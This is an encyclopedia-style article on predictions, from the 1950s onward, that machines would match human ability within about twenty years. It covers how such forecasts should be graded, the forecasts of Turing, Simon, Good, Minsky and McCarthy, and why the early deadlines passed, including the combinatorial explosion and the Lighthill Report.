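# Predictions since the 1950s that machines would match human ability within about twenty years

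## What was predicted, and what would count as success

In 1960 the American economist and computing pioneer Herbert Simon wrote, in an essay on the future of the corporation, that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts of many such forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, counts it among the most often quoted in the history of artificial intelligence (AI). Twenty years later no such machine existed. Other researchers gave similar dates before and after Simon. For about seventy years, people have been predicting a machine with the general abilities of a person, often within a couple of decades. People mostly cite this record to dismiss new forecasts. Whether it justifies dismissing them depends on what the earlier forecasters promised, why the early dates passed without the machine,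 and how often forecasters have expected too little.

Researchers have mainly tried to build such machines in two ways. Symbolic AI, the main approach from the 1950s to the 1980s, uses programs that reason by applying written rules to symbols. For example, a programmer states the facts and rules of geometry, and the program works out what follows. Deep learning, the approach behind today's chatbots, trains many-layered neural networks (webs of simple numerical units loosely modelled on nerve cells) on large amounts of data, so nobody has to write the rules. An AI winter is a period when funding and confidence fell after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom dates the start of one AI winter to the mid-1970s and another to the late 1980s.

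### Four meanings of "human-level"

Human-level machine intelligence is a machine's ability to do the range of intellectual work that a person can do or, in stricter versions, all work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a newer name for much the same thing. Neither phrase settles what the machine has to do, and forecasters have run together at least four different achievements. In 1970 *Life* magazine printed a forecast of a single machine that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. (The magazine attributed it to the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who denied having said it.)

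Passing for human in conversation is the oldest of the four. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a substitute for the question of whether machines can think. In his test, now called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both of which try to come across as the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell them apart. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 of these games, each lasting up to five minutes. When they instructed OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of its games. Without the persona, they picked it in 36%. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included as a check on the interrogators, in 23%.

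That looks like a pass, but when Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, only one participant mistook the language model for a person. The model was the older GPT-4, so the extra time may not explain the whole difference, but participants did take more than five minutes to decide. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a trial in which over 1.5 million players each had a two-minute chat with one partner, human or bot, and guessed correctly in 60% of the games against a bot. Turing once gave figures for his game, a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes, but *Who are you?* points out that these belong to a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, so they were never the pass mark.

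Matching people at intellectual tasks is a broader demand. Bostrom describes it as common sense plus an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) lists a large collection of tasks that test particular cognitive abilities and sets the standard at what a well-educated person can frequently do. It leaves out motor skills and the sense of touch, on the ground that they measure the quality of a body rather than a mind. It also leaves out economically valuable specialised know-how, so meeting the definition would not show how many jobs a machine would automate. Even a definition this careful depends on choices that short forecasts usually leave unstated. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, identifies three in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which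 tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

Economic definitions use paid work as the standard instead of a list of abilities. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects several definitions, including one that requires that most of the tasks people do for pay could be automated. It also includes press reports from December 2024 about an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. A machine that cannot fix a sink could still meet a definition that requires "most" work, but it would not meet Simon's standard of "any" work.

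In expert surveys, the predicted date can change greatly with the question asked. According to Aguilera Briones, the median date for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers is 2047, while the median for full automation of labour is 2116. The machines expected in 2047 would seem to make every job automatable, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain except by how people understood the two questions.

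Another possible test is physical work with a robot body, such as laying bricks, changing a bandage or clearing a table in a kitchen the robot has never seen. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) grades this ability on five levels, modelled on the levels of autonomous driving. Level 1 is help with a limited set of elementary tasks, and the review placed the robots of spring 2025 between levels 1 and 2. Many definitions of AGI leave out physical tasks. *Unsocial Intelligence* objects that these tasks are, on the face of it, no harder to specify than mental ones, so leaving them out amounts to a judgement about whose work matters. The objection seems fair for definitions, but for grading old forecasts, what the forecaster chose to include matters more than which choice is better. Simon's forecast covered "any work", which includes physical work.

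The same prediction can be right or wrong depending on what the forecaster meant by human-level AI. Two people might have said in 2005 that it was twenty years away, one thinking of written work such as essays and the other of any work a person can do. If a program in 2025 wrote good essays but had no body, the first could claim success, while the second would have missed because the program couldn't lift a box. The program might well pass under the conversational definition, given a suitable persona and a short enough chat. To apply the economic definition, somebody would first have to work out what share of paid work consists of writing.

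Aguilera Briones did something similar with a real claim, that current generative systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on a psychological profile of abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without data on machines replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and AI systems have improved a good deal since, so the individual results are weak evidence. The disagreement between definitions is more useful, because all the results concern the same systems.

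### How to grade a forecast

A forecast's due date is the year by which the forecaster said the event would happen, and its horizon is the number of years from when the forecast was made to that date. Simon's forecast has a horizon of twenty years and a due date of 1980.

Forecasts should be graded on their original wording, because Muehlhauser often found discrepancies between what the early researchers wrote and what later books attributed to them. A single word can matter. When Simon wrote that machines would be "capable" of any work, he was making a claim about technology, and he did not expect them to take all the jobs. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) recounts that Simon's essay left people the advantage in work that calls for flexible use of the senses, hands and legs.

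Once the wording of a forecast is established, its loose phrases must be defined so that an observer could check them. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, warn that whoever does this can cheat by overstating a claim they dislike or weakening one of their own until it is safe. They cite the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 as a forecast that needs no further definition. The experiments of 2025 suggest that it does need more, because it doesn't specify the length of the conversation or the number of players, and those may be enough to turn a pass into a failure.

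The dates are ambiguous too, since "within twenty years" can mean a deadline or a range. Simon's phrase means 1980 if it is a deadline, but 1970 if it is a range from 1960 to 1980 and the midpoint is used. Armstrong and Sotala reduced 95 forecasts to a single year each. They used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% probability. For phrases such as "within thirty years", Armstrong made a judgement call based on the surrounding text. When a forecaster had predicted only a partial AI, or a superhuman one, he used that date without correcting it. These choices are reasonable, but a graph of the resulting dates reflects Armstrong's decisions as well as the forecasters'.

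A single outcome can prove a flat prediction like Simon's wrong, but forecasts stated as probabilities can only be graded properly as a group, by checking whether about a tenth of the events rated at 10% happened. The survey results that Aguilera Briones cites include a 10% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2027. If 2027 ends without such machines, that estimate will not have been wrong, since a forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance expects it not to happen nine times out of ten.

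Some forecasts also carry a condition, and are neither right nor wrong until that condition is met. In a 1959 passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, provided that it came within a hundred years at all, which he thought more likely than not. That gives a range of about 13 to 30 years, or roughly 1972 to 1989. Strictly, the range applies only if someone builds the machine by 2059. If nobody does, the twenty-year estimate will never have been tested, but the outcome will count against Good's view that the machine would probably arrive within a century. A reader in 1990 could still have said that the guess was looking poor. The forecast's main weakness is the phrase "really useful", which could describe a lot of software that nobody would call a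 brain.

### Always twenty years away

Bostrom writes that people in the 1940s often expected machines to match human intelligence in about twenty years, and that since then the expected date "has been receding at a rate of one year per year." He suggests that twenty years appeals to forecasters because it is soon enough to hold an audience but leaves time for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. A technology that will have a big impact in five or ten years is usually in limited use already, and one that will reshape the world in under fifteen probably exists as a laboratory prototype, so a forecaster who gives a shorter date can be asked to show the technology. Twenty years may also be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career, which limits the damage to their reputation if they are wrong. In his view, the failed predictions show that the problem was harder than the pioneers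 thought, but not how hard it is or that such machines will never be built.

The joke that human-level machines are always twenty years away can be tested by comparing forecasts made in different years. Let *t* be the year of a forecast, *D* the date it predicts and *h* = *D* − *t* the horizon. If the joke is right, *h* stays near 20 and *D* rises by one year each year. If forecasters were instead tracking a real, fixed date, *D* would stay the same and *h* would shrink by one year each year. Suppose, for illustration, that the true date were 2040. Well-informed forecasters would have given a horizon of 80 years in 1960, 40 in 2000 and 20 in 2020, while forecasters who always say twenty years would have predicted 1980, then 2020, then 2040. The two groups would agree in 2020, so telling them apart requires forecasts from several decades. In an intermediate case, where the predicted date slips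 by six months a year, forecasters keep postponing it but the horizon still shrinks.

Armstrong and Sotala tested a looser form of the claim, that AI is always 15 to 25 years off, on their 95 forecasts. Any such test needs comparable forecasts. If the early ones are about machines doing any work and the later ones about machines holding a conversation, the predicted wait could stay the same despite real progress, because the forecasts are for different achievements. The forecasters also change. Bostrom compares expectations from the 1940s with those of "futurists" in 2014, who need not resemble the researchers of any earlier period. An average can also mislead, since forecasts scattered between five and fifty years may average about twenty even if nobody predicted twenty.

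A constant twenty-year horizon would not by itself prove that the forecasters were fooling themselves. Suppose the machine depends on one discovery, which has a one-in-twenty chance of being made in any given year. The average wait is twenty years at the outset and still twenty years after half a century without the discovery, just as a die that has not shown a six for a long time is no closer to showing one. Someone who believed this could reasonably say "twenty years" every year. But they would have to add that there is about a 36% chance of still having no machine when the twenty years are up, and Simon's sentence includes no such caveat.

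## 1950–1972: the founders' forecasts

Turing made the first of these forecasts and allowed more time than most later forecasters. In the paper that introduced his test, Turing (1950) predicted that "in about fifty years' time", or around 2000, programmers could make a computer do so well in the test that, after five minutes, the average interrogator would identify it correctly no more than 70% of the time. He presented this as a conjecture, and thought conjectures harmless as long as readers could tell them from proved facts.

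Turing also predicted that the computer would need about a billion binary digits of memory. The machine then working at Manchester held about 165,000, so he expected a 6,000-fold increase. A billion binary digits is about 125 megabytes, and an ordinary home computer in 2000 had many times that on its hard disk. But nobody had the program, and it might not have fit in a billion digits. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute tests, interrogators took the language model Llama 3.1 for the human in 56% of its games. That model has 405 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At the usual sixteen binary digits each, they need roughly 6,500 times the space Turing allowed, though a more compact program might need less.

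When Turing's fifty years were up, Dartmouth College held a contest between people and programs. The people won, according to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000), and the philosopher James Moor, who coordinated the event, saw no dramatic improvement in that year's entries. *The status and future of the Turing test* (2001) treated the result as disconfirming Turing's forecast, with no serious competitor in sight. Language models had passed the 30% mark by 2025, so Turing's date was up to 25 years too early.

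Turing gave a much longer estimate for a harder version of the game. In January 1952, he, the mathematician Max Newman and colleagues debated on BBC radio in *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* Newman asked about a test with "no questions barred", and Turing replied that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance. Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, uses the exchange to argue that his supposed prediction of a pass around 2000 is a myth. She is right about the unrestricted test, but he did make the fifty-year forecast, and it failed even with a short game and a low threshold. Unusually among the founders' dated forecasts, the radio estimate could still prove too long, because it is a minimum and fails only if a machine succeeds before 2052.

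### Four predictions for 1967

Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell expected results much sooner. In 1957 Simon gave a talk they had written together, and the journal *Operations Research* printed it early the next year. The economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces long extracts. Simon said that computers had so far handled well-structured problems, which a person can state in numbers and solve by a known method. Most of an executive's decisions are ill-structured. An executive drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words, and no formula produces them. Researchers had begun to program computers for such problems too, using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that steer a search towards the likelier possibilities without guaranteeing an answer. Simon warned that working examples were "still very few", then made four predictions for the next ten years.

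Simon predicted that a digital computer would be the world's chess champion by 1967, unless the rules kept it out. He still stood by this when Burck (1964) wrote *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article for *Fortune*, although no chess program then played much better than an advanced novice. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years late. That autumn Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, graded Simon and Newell's predictions for an internet discussion group. He noted that the match wasn't for an official world title, although Kasparov was widely regarded as the best human player.

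Simon also said that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". The nearest match Sullivan could think of was a result from 1996, when software at Argonne National Laboratory proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean, which means roughly that a certain short set of rules for "or" and "not" is enough to give all of ordinary true-or-false logic. The software found the proof, but it didn't "discover" the theorem, because Herbert Robbins had posed the question in the 1930s and mathematicians had been stuck on it since. Even if the result counts, it came 29 years after Simon's deadline.

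The third prediction was that a computer would write music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". Simon had in mind the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois that was already composing music that a "competent judge" had recommended to him. But in 1964 Burck reported a general view that the *Illiac Suite* was nothing special and that repeated hearings tended to exasperate people. In 1997 Sullivan still had no candidate to offer and asked the other members of the group for one.

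Conversable Economist's version of the fourth prediction omits words that change its meaning. It has Simon predicting that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs "or of qualitative statements". Nearly any theory in psychology is a qualitative statement, so this version was already true on the day of the talk. In Sullivan's longer version, the statements have to be "about the characteristics of computer programs", so Simon was predicting that most psychologists would come to describe the mind as a program. Simon described it that way himself. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him as saying that programs which simulate human thought are psychological theories, with the same standing as the differential equations of physics. Sullivan found the prediction hard to assess because psychology is so varied, but thought computer models of thought were influential by the 1990s.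 That is less than Simon predicted, so the prediction looks wrong, though only a count of theories could settle it.

A machine could have done everything on the list and still lacked ordinary abilities, such as answering a telephone. Simon also made a broader prediction, that machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people had applied their minds, but he set no ten-year deadline for it and said only that it would happen "in a visible future".

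### "Any work that a man can do"

Three years later, Simon attached a date to something like the broader claim, predicting that machines would be able to do any work within twenty years. The sentence is now cited with two dates. AGIRecord, a website that records AI forecasts, takes it from Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which would put the deadline at 1985. Muehlhauser quotes it from a 1960 text. The 1965 book was a reprint, so the correct deadline is 1980. Anyone plotting forecasts over time could misdate the sentence or count it twice.

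It is less certain which 1960 text Simon's famous sentence comes from. *This week in The History of AI*, a blog series, names *The New Science of Management Decision*. Another possible source is Simon's chapter from the same year on whether machines would manage the corporation, which Langlois discusses at length. But that chapter is set in 1985, twenty-five years ahead, while the passage around the sentence looks twenty years ahead, so *The New Science of Management Decision* seems the more likely source.

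Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate the hype in Simon's sentence, and he bases this on what Simon wrote next to it. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs that involve dealing with rough physical surroundings. He listed some manual work, the control of machinery such as earth-movers, some kinds of problem-solving, and face-to-face services. On this reading, it isn't clear that he was talking about human-level machine intelligence.

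The argument depends on what comparative advantage means. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 60 invoices or repair 6 pumps, while a person can process 3 invoices or repair 2 pumps. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to repair one pump it could process 10 invoices, while the person could process only one and a half. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense to leave the pumps to the person. A worker can therefore keep a comparative advantage over a machine that outperforms them at everything, so Simon's list of jobs for people doesn't show that he thought machines would be unable to do them. He distinguished the two questions himself by opening the sentence about machines with "Technologically" and the one about people with "Economically".

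Simon's words can therefore be read literally, and as a claim about technology they were wrong. The plural "machines" leaves some doubt about what he meant, because thousands of specialised devices could together do any work without any of them having general intelligence. Such a collection would still meet the strict standard of doing all work, but nobody came near that standard by 1980. His economics lasted better. In 2002, Langlois judged that the predictions in the corporation chapter, where Simon distinguished people from machines in much the same way, had held up remarkably well.

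### Good's moving date

Muehlhauser found four forecasts that I. J. Good made between 1959 and 1970. In 1959 Good guessed 1979, with a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" within the twentieth century, meaning one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years.

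Between 1959 and 1970, Good's central date moved from 1979 to 1994, or fifteen years in eleven. If he had said "twenty years" every time, it would have moved eleven. The whole slip came after 1962, when his date was 1978; over the next eight years it receded by sixteen. His horizon was 20 years in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970, so by his own estimate the goal was further away at the end than at the start.

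Some of the change in his dates may reflect a change in what he was predicting. The "really useful artificial brain" he forecast in 1959 sounds easier to build than an ultraintelligent machine, although he expected one to lead to the other. His forecasts of 1962 and 1970 both concern machines that surpass human scientists, and the delay between those two is larger. The ranges he gave in 1959 and 1970, both of which had ended by 2004, overlap from 1984 to 1989, so in 1970 he could have claimed to be revising within his own uncertainty.

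In his 1962 forecast, Good wrote that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but that its ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. He concluded that most of the difficulty must lie in reaching the level of a small lizard, even though a lizard can't play draughts. Whoever managed that could reach the level of a baby by spending many times more, then educate the result and ask it to design a better machine. He put the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 dollars, or about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. This is a good argument about where the difficulty lies, but it doesn't support the date of 1978, because it doesn't address how long it would take to reach the lizard's level.

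### Minsky and McCarthy

Minsky's forecasts became firmer with time. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016 without seeing this happen, but because he wrote "may", the sentence was never strictly wrong. In 1964 Burck reported Minsky's prediction that in thirty years computers would be smarter than people "in many ways". This is nearly impossible to grade, since even a pocket calculator is smarter than people in at least one way. Minsky also thought a machine might be capable of reasonable conversation in ten years, or in five if researchers worked hard, or never if they loafed.

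By 1967 Minsky had stopped hedging. He was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". This is the clearest miss among the forecasts he published under his own name. If a generation is twenty to thirty years, it fell due between 1987 and 1997. In 1997 a computer beat the best chess player in the world, but most intellectual abilities were still beyond machines.

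John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, left no such text from the period. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of "building a fully intelligent machine in a decade", and called the goal plausible for its time. Moravec was writing 25 years later, and a goal is a weaker claim than a prediction. Later remarks that Muehlhauser collected suggest that McCarthy had once expected faster progress. In 2006 he said the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, the field's founding event, had disappointed him mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". In 1977 he told a reporter that matching human ability would take five to 500 years, and that the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. Almost any outcome would fit that range, and he seems to have been joking and to have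 given up on predicting dates.

### The *Life* article

The most extravagant forecast of the period, which may have been invented, appeared in *Life* in November 1970. In an article about Shakey, a wheeled robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being", and that within months it would teach itself to genius level. Darrach wrote that other researchers found the timetable a little wishful and asked for fifteen years.

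Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach at the laboratory, told the historian Pamela McCorduck that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Raphael also said that Darrach described Shakey hurrying from office to office, though the team had never demonstrated the robot to him because they were busy changing computers. Muehlhauser points out other errors that anyone can check. Darrach misspelled the robot's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that Shakey, with the right equipment, could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, though it could barely get down a straight corridor.

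All this makes Darrach an unreliable source, but it doesn't establish what Minsky believed in 1970. Minsky later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no sign of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, and no copy of the 1970 rebuttal. The quotation also isn't wildly out of character, given the remark about conversation in five or ten years that Burck printed in 1964. Minsky's 1967 statement is enough to show that he was overoptimistic, but the 1970 forecast shouldn't count as his, because Darrach is so unreliable and Minsky denied the words.

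### Why the optimism seemed reasonable

The founders too easily look foolish in hindsight, but they had some good evidence for their forecasts. *AI prediction case study 1*, which examines the expectations of the Dartmouth workshop, opens by warning that people tend to think past events were inevitable and that everyone at the time should have known it.

Much of the evidence behind the founders' forecasts came from early programs. *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (Skinner, 2012) recounts that at the end of 1955 graduate students ran the first AI program, the Logic Theorist, by hand, using cards to stand for the data. Newell and Simon wrote it with the programmer J. C. Shaw. On a computer it later proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's work on the logical basis of mathematics, and at least one proof was shorter and more elegant than the original. In 1960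 Licklider wrote in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that a geometry program worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar mistakes. Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a draughts program that learned by storing earlier positions and how they had turned out, and by adjusting the way it judged new ones. It was soon beating him consistently, which showed that a program can play better than its programmer.

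Some of these programs did work that people were paid for. Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT studied how an investment trust officer chose securities and wrote the steps into a program. Burck reported that in several tests it predicted the officer's portfolios down to the companies and the number of shares. The progress from the students with their cards to Clarkson's program had taken less than ten years, and someone who extrapolated it over another twenty could reasonably have arrived at something like Simon's forecast.

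Advances in hardware and new funding also seemed to support the forecasts. The integrated circuit, which puts many components on one piece of silicon, dates from 1959. In the early 1960s ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began to fund computer science on a scale that Skinner compares to a door opening on a flood. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was not keen on predicting dates, but he expected circuits to shrink within a decade by as much as they had when the transistor replaced the vacuum tube. He also pointed out that people tend to extrapolate in straight lines while technology grows exponentially, so predictions are more often too timid than too bold. Better programming seemed to help even without new machines. In 1961 Minsky said that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, was solving problems ten times harder than it had two or three years before.

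The founders also believed that chess could stand in for the rest of intelligence. Feigenbaum and McCorduck, in a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, recall the young researchers' faith that whoever understood great chess would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual behavior". If a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, a researcher could look for them anywhere, and chess had exact rules, a clear winner and a reputation for being difficult. On this view, a machine chess champion in 1967 would have been evidence that general intelligence was close.

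The weak step is the assumption that the same principles are behind everything. Feigenbaum and McCorduck observe that many brilliant chess players are not exceptional at anything else, and that many brilliant people play mediocre chess. Both facts were available in 1957. Samuel saw the problem from his own work. He told Burck that his program beat him because its memory, accuracy and speed let it do in seconds a detailed and unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. He said the same would be true of a championship chess program. He was right. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov 33 years later, brought nobody much closer to a machine that could read Shakespeare or grease a car.

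The historian Harvey Newquist describes another belief, that scientists would find out how people think within a matter of years. Learning this seemed a minor obstacle, and if it had been, the rest of the programme would have looked like engineering.

### The people who disagreed

Not everyone was persuaded. In 1961 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, gave a lecture on what computers could and could not do, which he began by admitting he was no expert on them. In the discussion afterwards, McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static and relied on practices already going out of date. Pierce said he was "not at all converted". Minsky then suggested that even the IBM 704, with a larger memory, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. He also offered to bet that the 704 could read print faster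 than a human. Pierce replied that these were "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait.

Later computers could read print, as Minsky had predicted, but his bet had no deadline, so he could not have lost it. Muehlhauser, who reproduces the exchange, concludes only that two leading experts could not persuade even a self-described outsider.

Shannon largely agreed with Pierce in the same discussion. He said computers were good at long sequences of arithmetic but bad at recognising patterns, at judgement and at insight. Those tasks might need a different kind of machine, in which groups of components work together and no single component has a job that anyone can describe. Designing it could require "very penetrating insights", and he didn't say when these might come. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but thought that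 machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

The *Fortune* article of 1964 records a similar spread of opinion. John Kelly of Bell Labs and Oliver Selfridge of MIT, who according to Burck disagreed about almost everything, jointly compared the field to pioneers on the edge of a new continent who had tested their axes on twigs, and added that "the continent may be two light-years across". The psychologist Ulric Neisser doubted that anyone would soon give a program the mixed motives and emotions that shape human thought. Samuel thought copying the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, but he expected businessmen to discuss problems with computers almost as they did with employees in about twenty years. In 1960 Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking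 of military significance until 1980. He suggested building machines to work alongside people in the meantime, and said the wait might be 10 years or 500.

Most early researchers published no date. Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to write their expectations down, in which case the surviving forecasts would make the field look more optimistic than it was. Looking back with knowledge of the outcome, he guesses that a few hours with people like Simon and Minsky might have persuaded him at the time, but that a week or more of study would probably have brought him closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published his critique of the field.

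The only count of expert opinion from the period dates from 1972, when the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence "at [the] adult human level". Of those who answered, 27% said within twenty years, 32% said in twenty to fifty, and 42% said more than fifty (figures are rounded). If the middle group's answers were spread evenly, the median forecast was about 2014, some 42 years away, which was about twice as long as Simon's forecast.

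Michie doesn't seem to have asked survey respondents how confident they were. The early promises were already failing by 1972, so a survey in 1960 might have found more optimists. Still, about a quarter of respondents expected success within twenty years, so the whole field did not always hold that view. Their forecast had proved wrong by 1992, but the largest group expected to wait more than fifty years, and that forecast had not been disproved by 2022.

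The founders' forecasts varied more than the joke about twenty years suggests. They tended to allow ten years for a particular feat, such as winning at chess, and fifteen to thirty years for general ability. The table lists the forecasts in order, with the forecaster's own phrase where he gave no number.

| Author | Year | Claim | Horizon | Due date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | A machine fools the average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes | About 50 years | About 2000 | Missed; language models had done it by 2025 |
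| Turing | 1952 | No machine stands a chance with "no questions barred" | At least 100 years | 2052 at the earliest | Not yet due |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 10 years | 1967 | Missed; Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 10 years | 1967 | Missed; partly met by the Robbins proof in 1996 |
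| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer writes music that critics value | 10 years | 1967 | Missed |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Most theories in psychology are programs or describe programs | 10 years | 1967 | Probably missed; hard to count |
| Good | 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5 | 1972–1989 | Missed on any demanding reading |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 20 years | 1980 (1985 if dated from the reprint) | Missed |
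| Minsky | 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Our lifetime" | 2016, the year he died | Had not happened; "may" protects it |
| Good | 1962 | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 16 years | 1978 | Missed |
| McCarthy, as Moravec reported in 1988 | 1963 | Goal of a fully intelligent machine | 10 years | 1973 | Missed |
| Minsky | 1964 | Computers are smarter than people "in many ways" | 30 years | 1994 | Too vague to grade |
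| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | Up to 35 years | 2000 | Had not happened |
| Minsky | 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | "A generation" | About 1987–1997 | Missed |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 24 years, give or take 10 | 1984–2004 | Missed |
| Minsky, according to *Life* | 1970 | A machine with average human general intelligence | 3 to 8 years | 1973–1978 | Missed, but Minsky denied saying it |
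| 27% of Michie's respondents | 1972 | Computers with adult human intelligence | 20 years or less | 1992 | Missed |

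## 1965–1980: why the first deadlines were missed

The first predictions to fail had deadlines of only two or three years. In 1957 a translation researcher expected a device to read a whole printed page at a glance within about two years. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory by 1963. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus recorded both failures and found much the same pattern across the field, with dramatic success on simple tasks followed by unexpected trouble with harder ones. By the early 1970s researchers could explain much of that trouble.

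### The combinatorial explosion

A program that chooses a chess move by looking ahead has to consider each of its own moves, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves. Looking ahead one half-move (one player's turn) therefore gives about 35 lines of play, two half-moves give about 1,225, and *d* half-moves give about 35 to the power *d*. At ten half-moves there are about 2.8 million billion lines, and a computer checking a million every second would need about 87 years to check them all. Researchers use the term "combinatorial explosion" for this exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger.

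| Half-moves ahead | Lines of play | Time at a million a second | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 million | 1.5 seconds | 0.0015 seconds |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 31 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 8 | 2,300 billion | 26 days | 38 minutes |
| 10 | 2.8 million billion | 87 years | 32 days |
| 12 | 3.4 billion billion | 107,000 years | 107 years |

A computer a thousand times faster searches only about two half-moves further in the same time. Doubling the speed adds about a fifth of a half-move, so if speeds double every two years, programmers wait about ten years for each extra half-move.

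Chess programs could get the same answer as a full search while checking fewer positions, using a technique called alpha–beta pruning. Suppose a program has found one safe move and is now checking another, which turns out to lose the queen to one of the opponent's replies. It can skip the other 34 replies, because one is enough to reject the move. If the program checks the best moves first, pruning cuts the ten-half-move search to about 105 million positions, which takes less than two minutes. But the number of positions still grows exponentially with depth, and a search of twenty half-moves would take about 175 years.

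To look further ahead, a chess program has to ignore moves that look bad, so it may miss a good one. Allen Newell recognized this problem in 1955. A program that never considers giving up its queen saves a lot of work, but it will overlook the rare position in which the sacrifice wins. His first idea was to have the program look for such sacrifices occasionally, at random. Dreyfus objected that it should look for them when they are relevant, and nobody had found a rule for that. In October 1960, the chess program that Newell wrote with Simon and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice.

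Chess is a mild case because its rules limit what can happen next. A program with common sense would have to combine facts about the whole world, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of facts. There are 161,700 ways to choose three facts from 100, but about 167 billion ways to choose three from 10,000. Giving the program a hundred times as many facts would therefore make its search about a million times longer.

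The Science Research Council, which funded science in British universities, wanted an outsider's opinion of AI, so the British mathematician James Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) identified a failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. In theorem proving, Lighthill wrote, this explosion rapidly cancelled out any advantage from more powerful computers. Programs that learned to recognise words from one speaker after another seemed feasible to him only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits.

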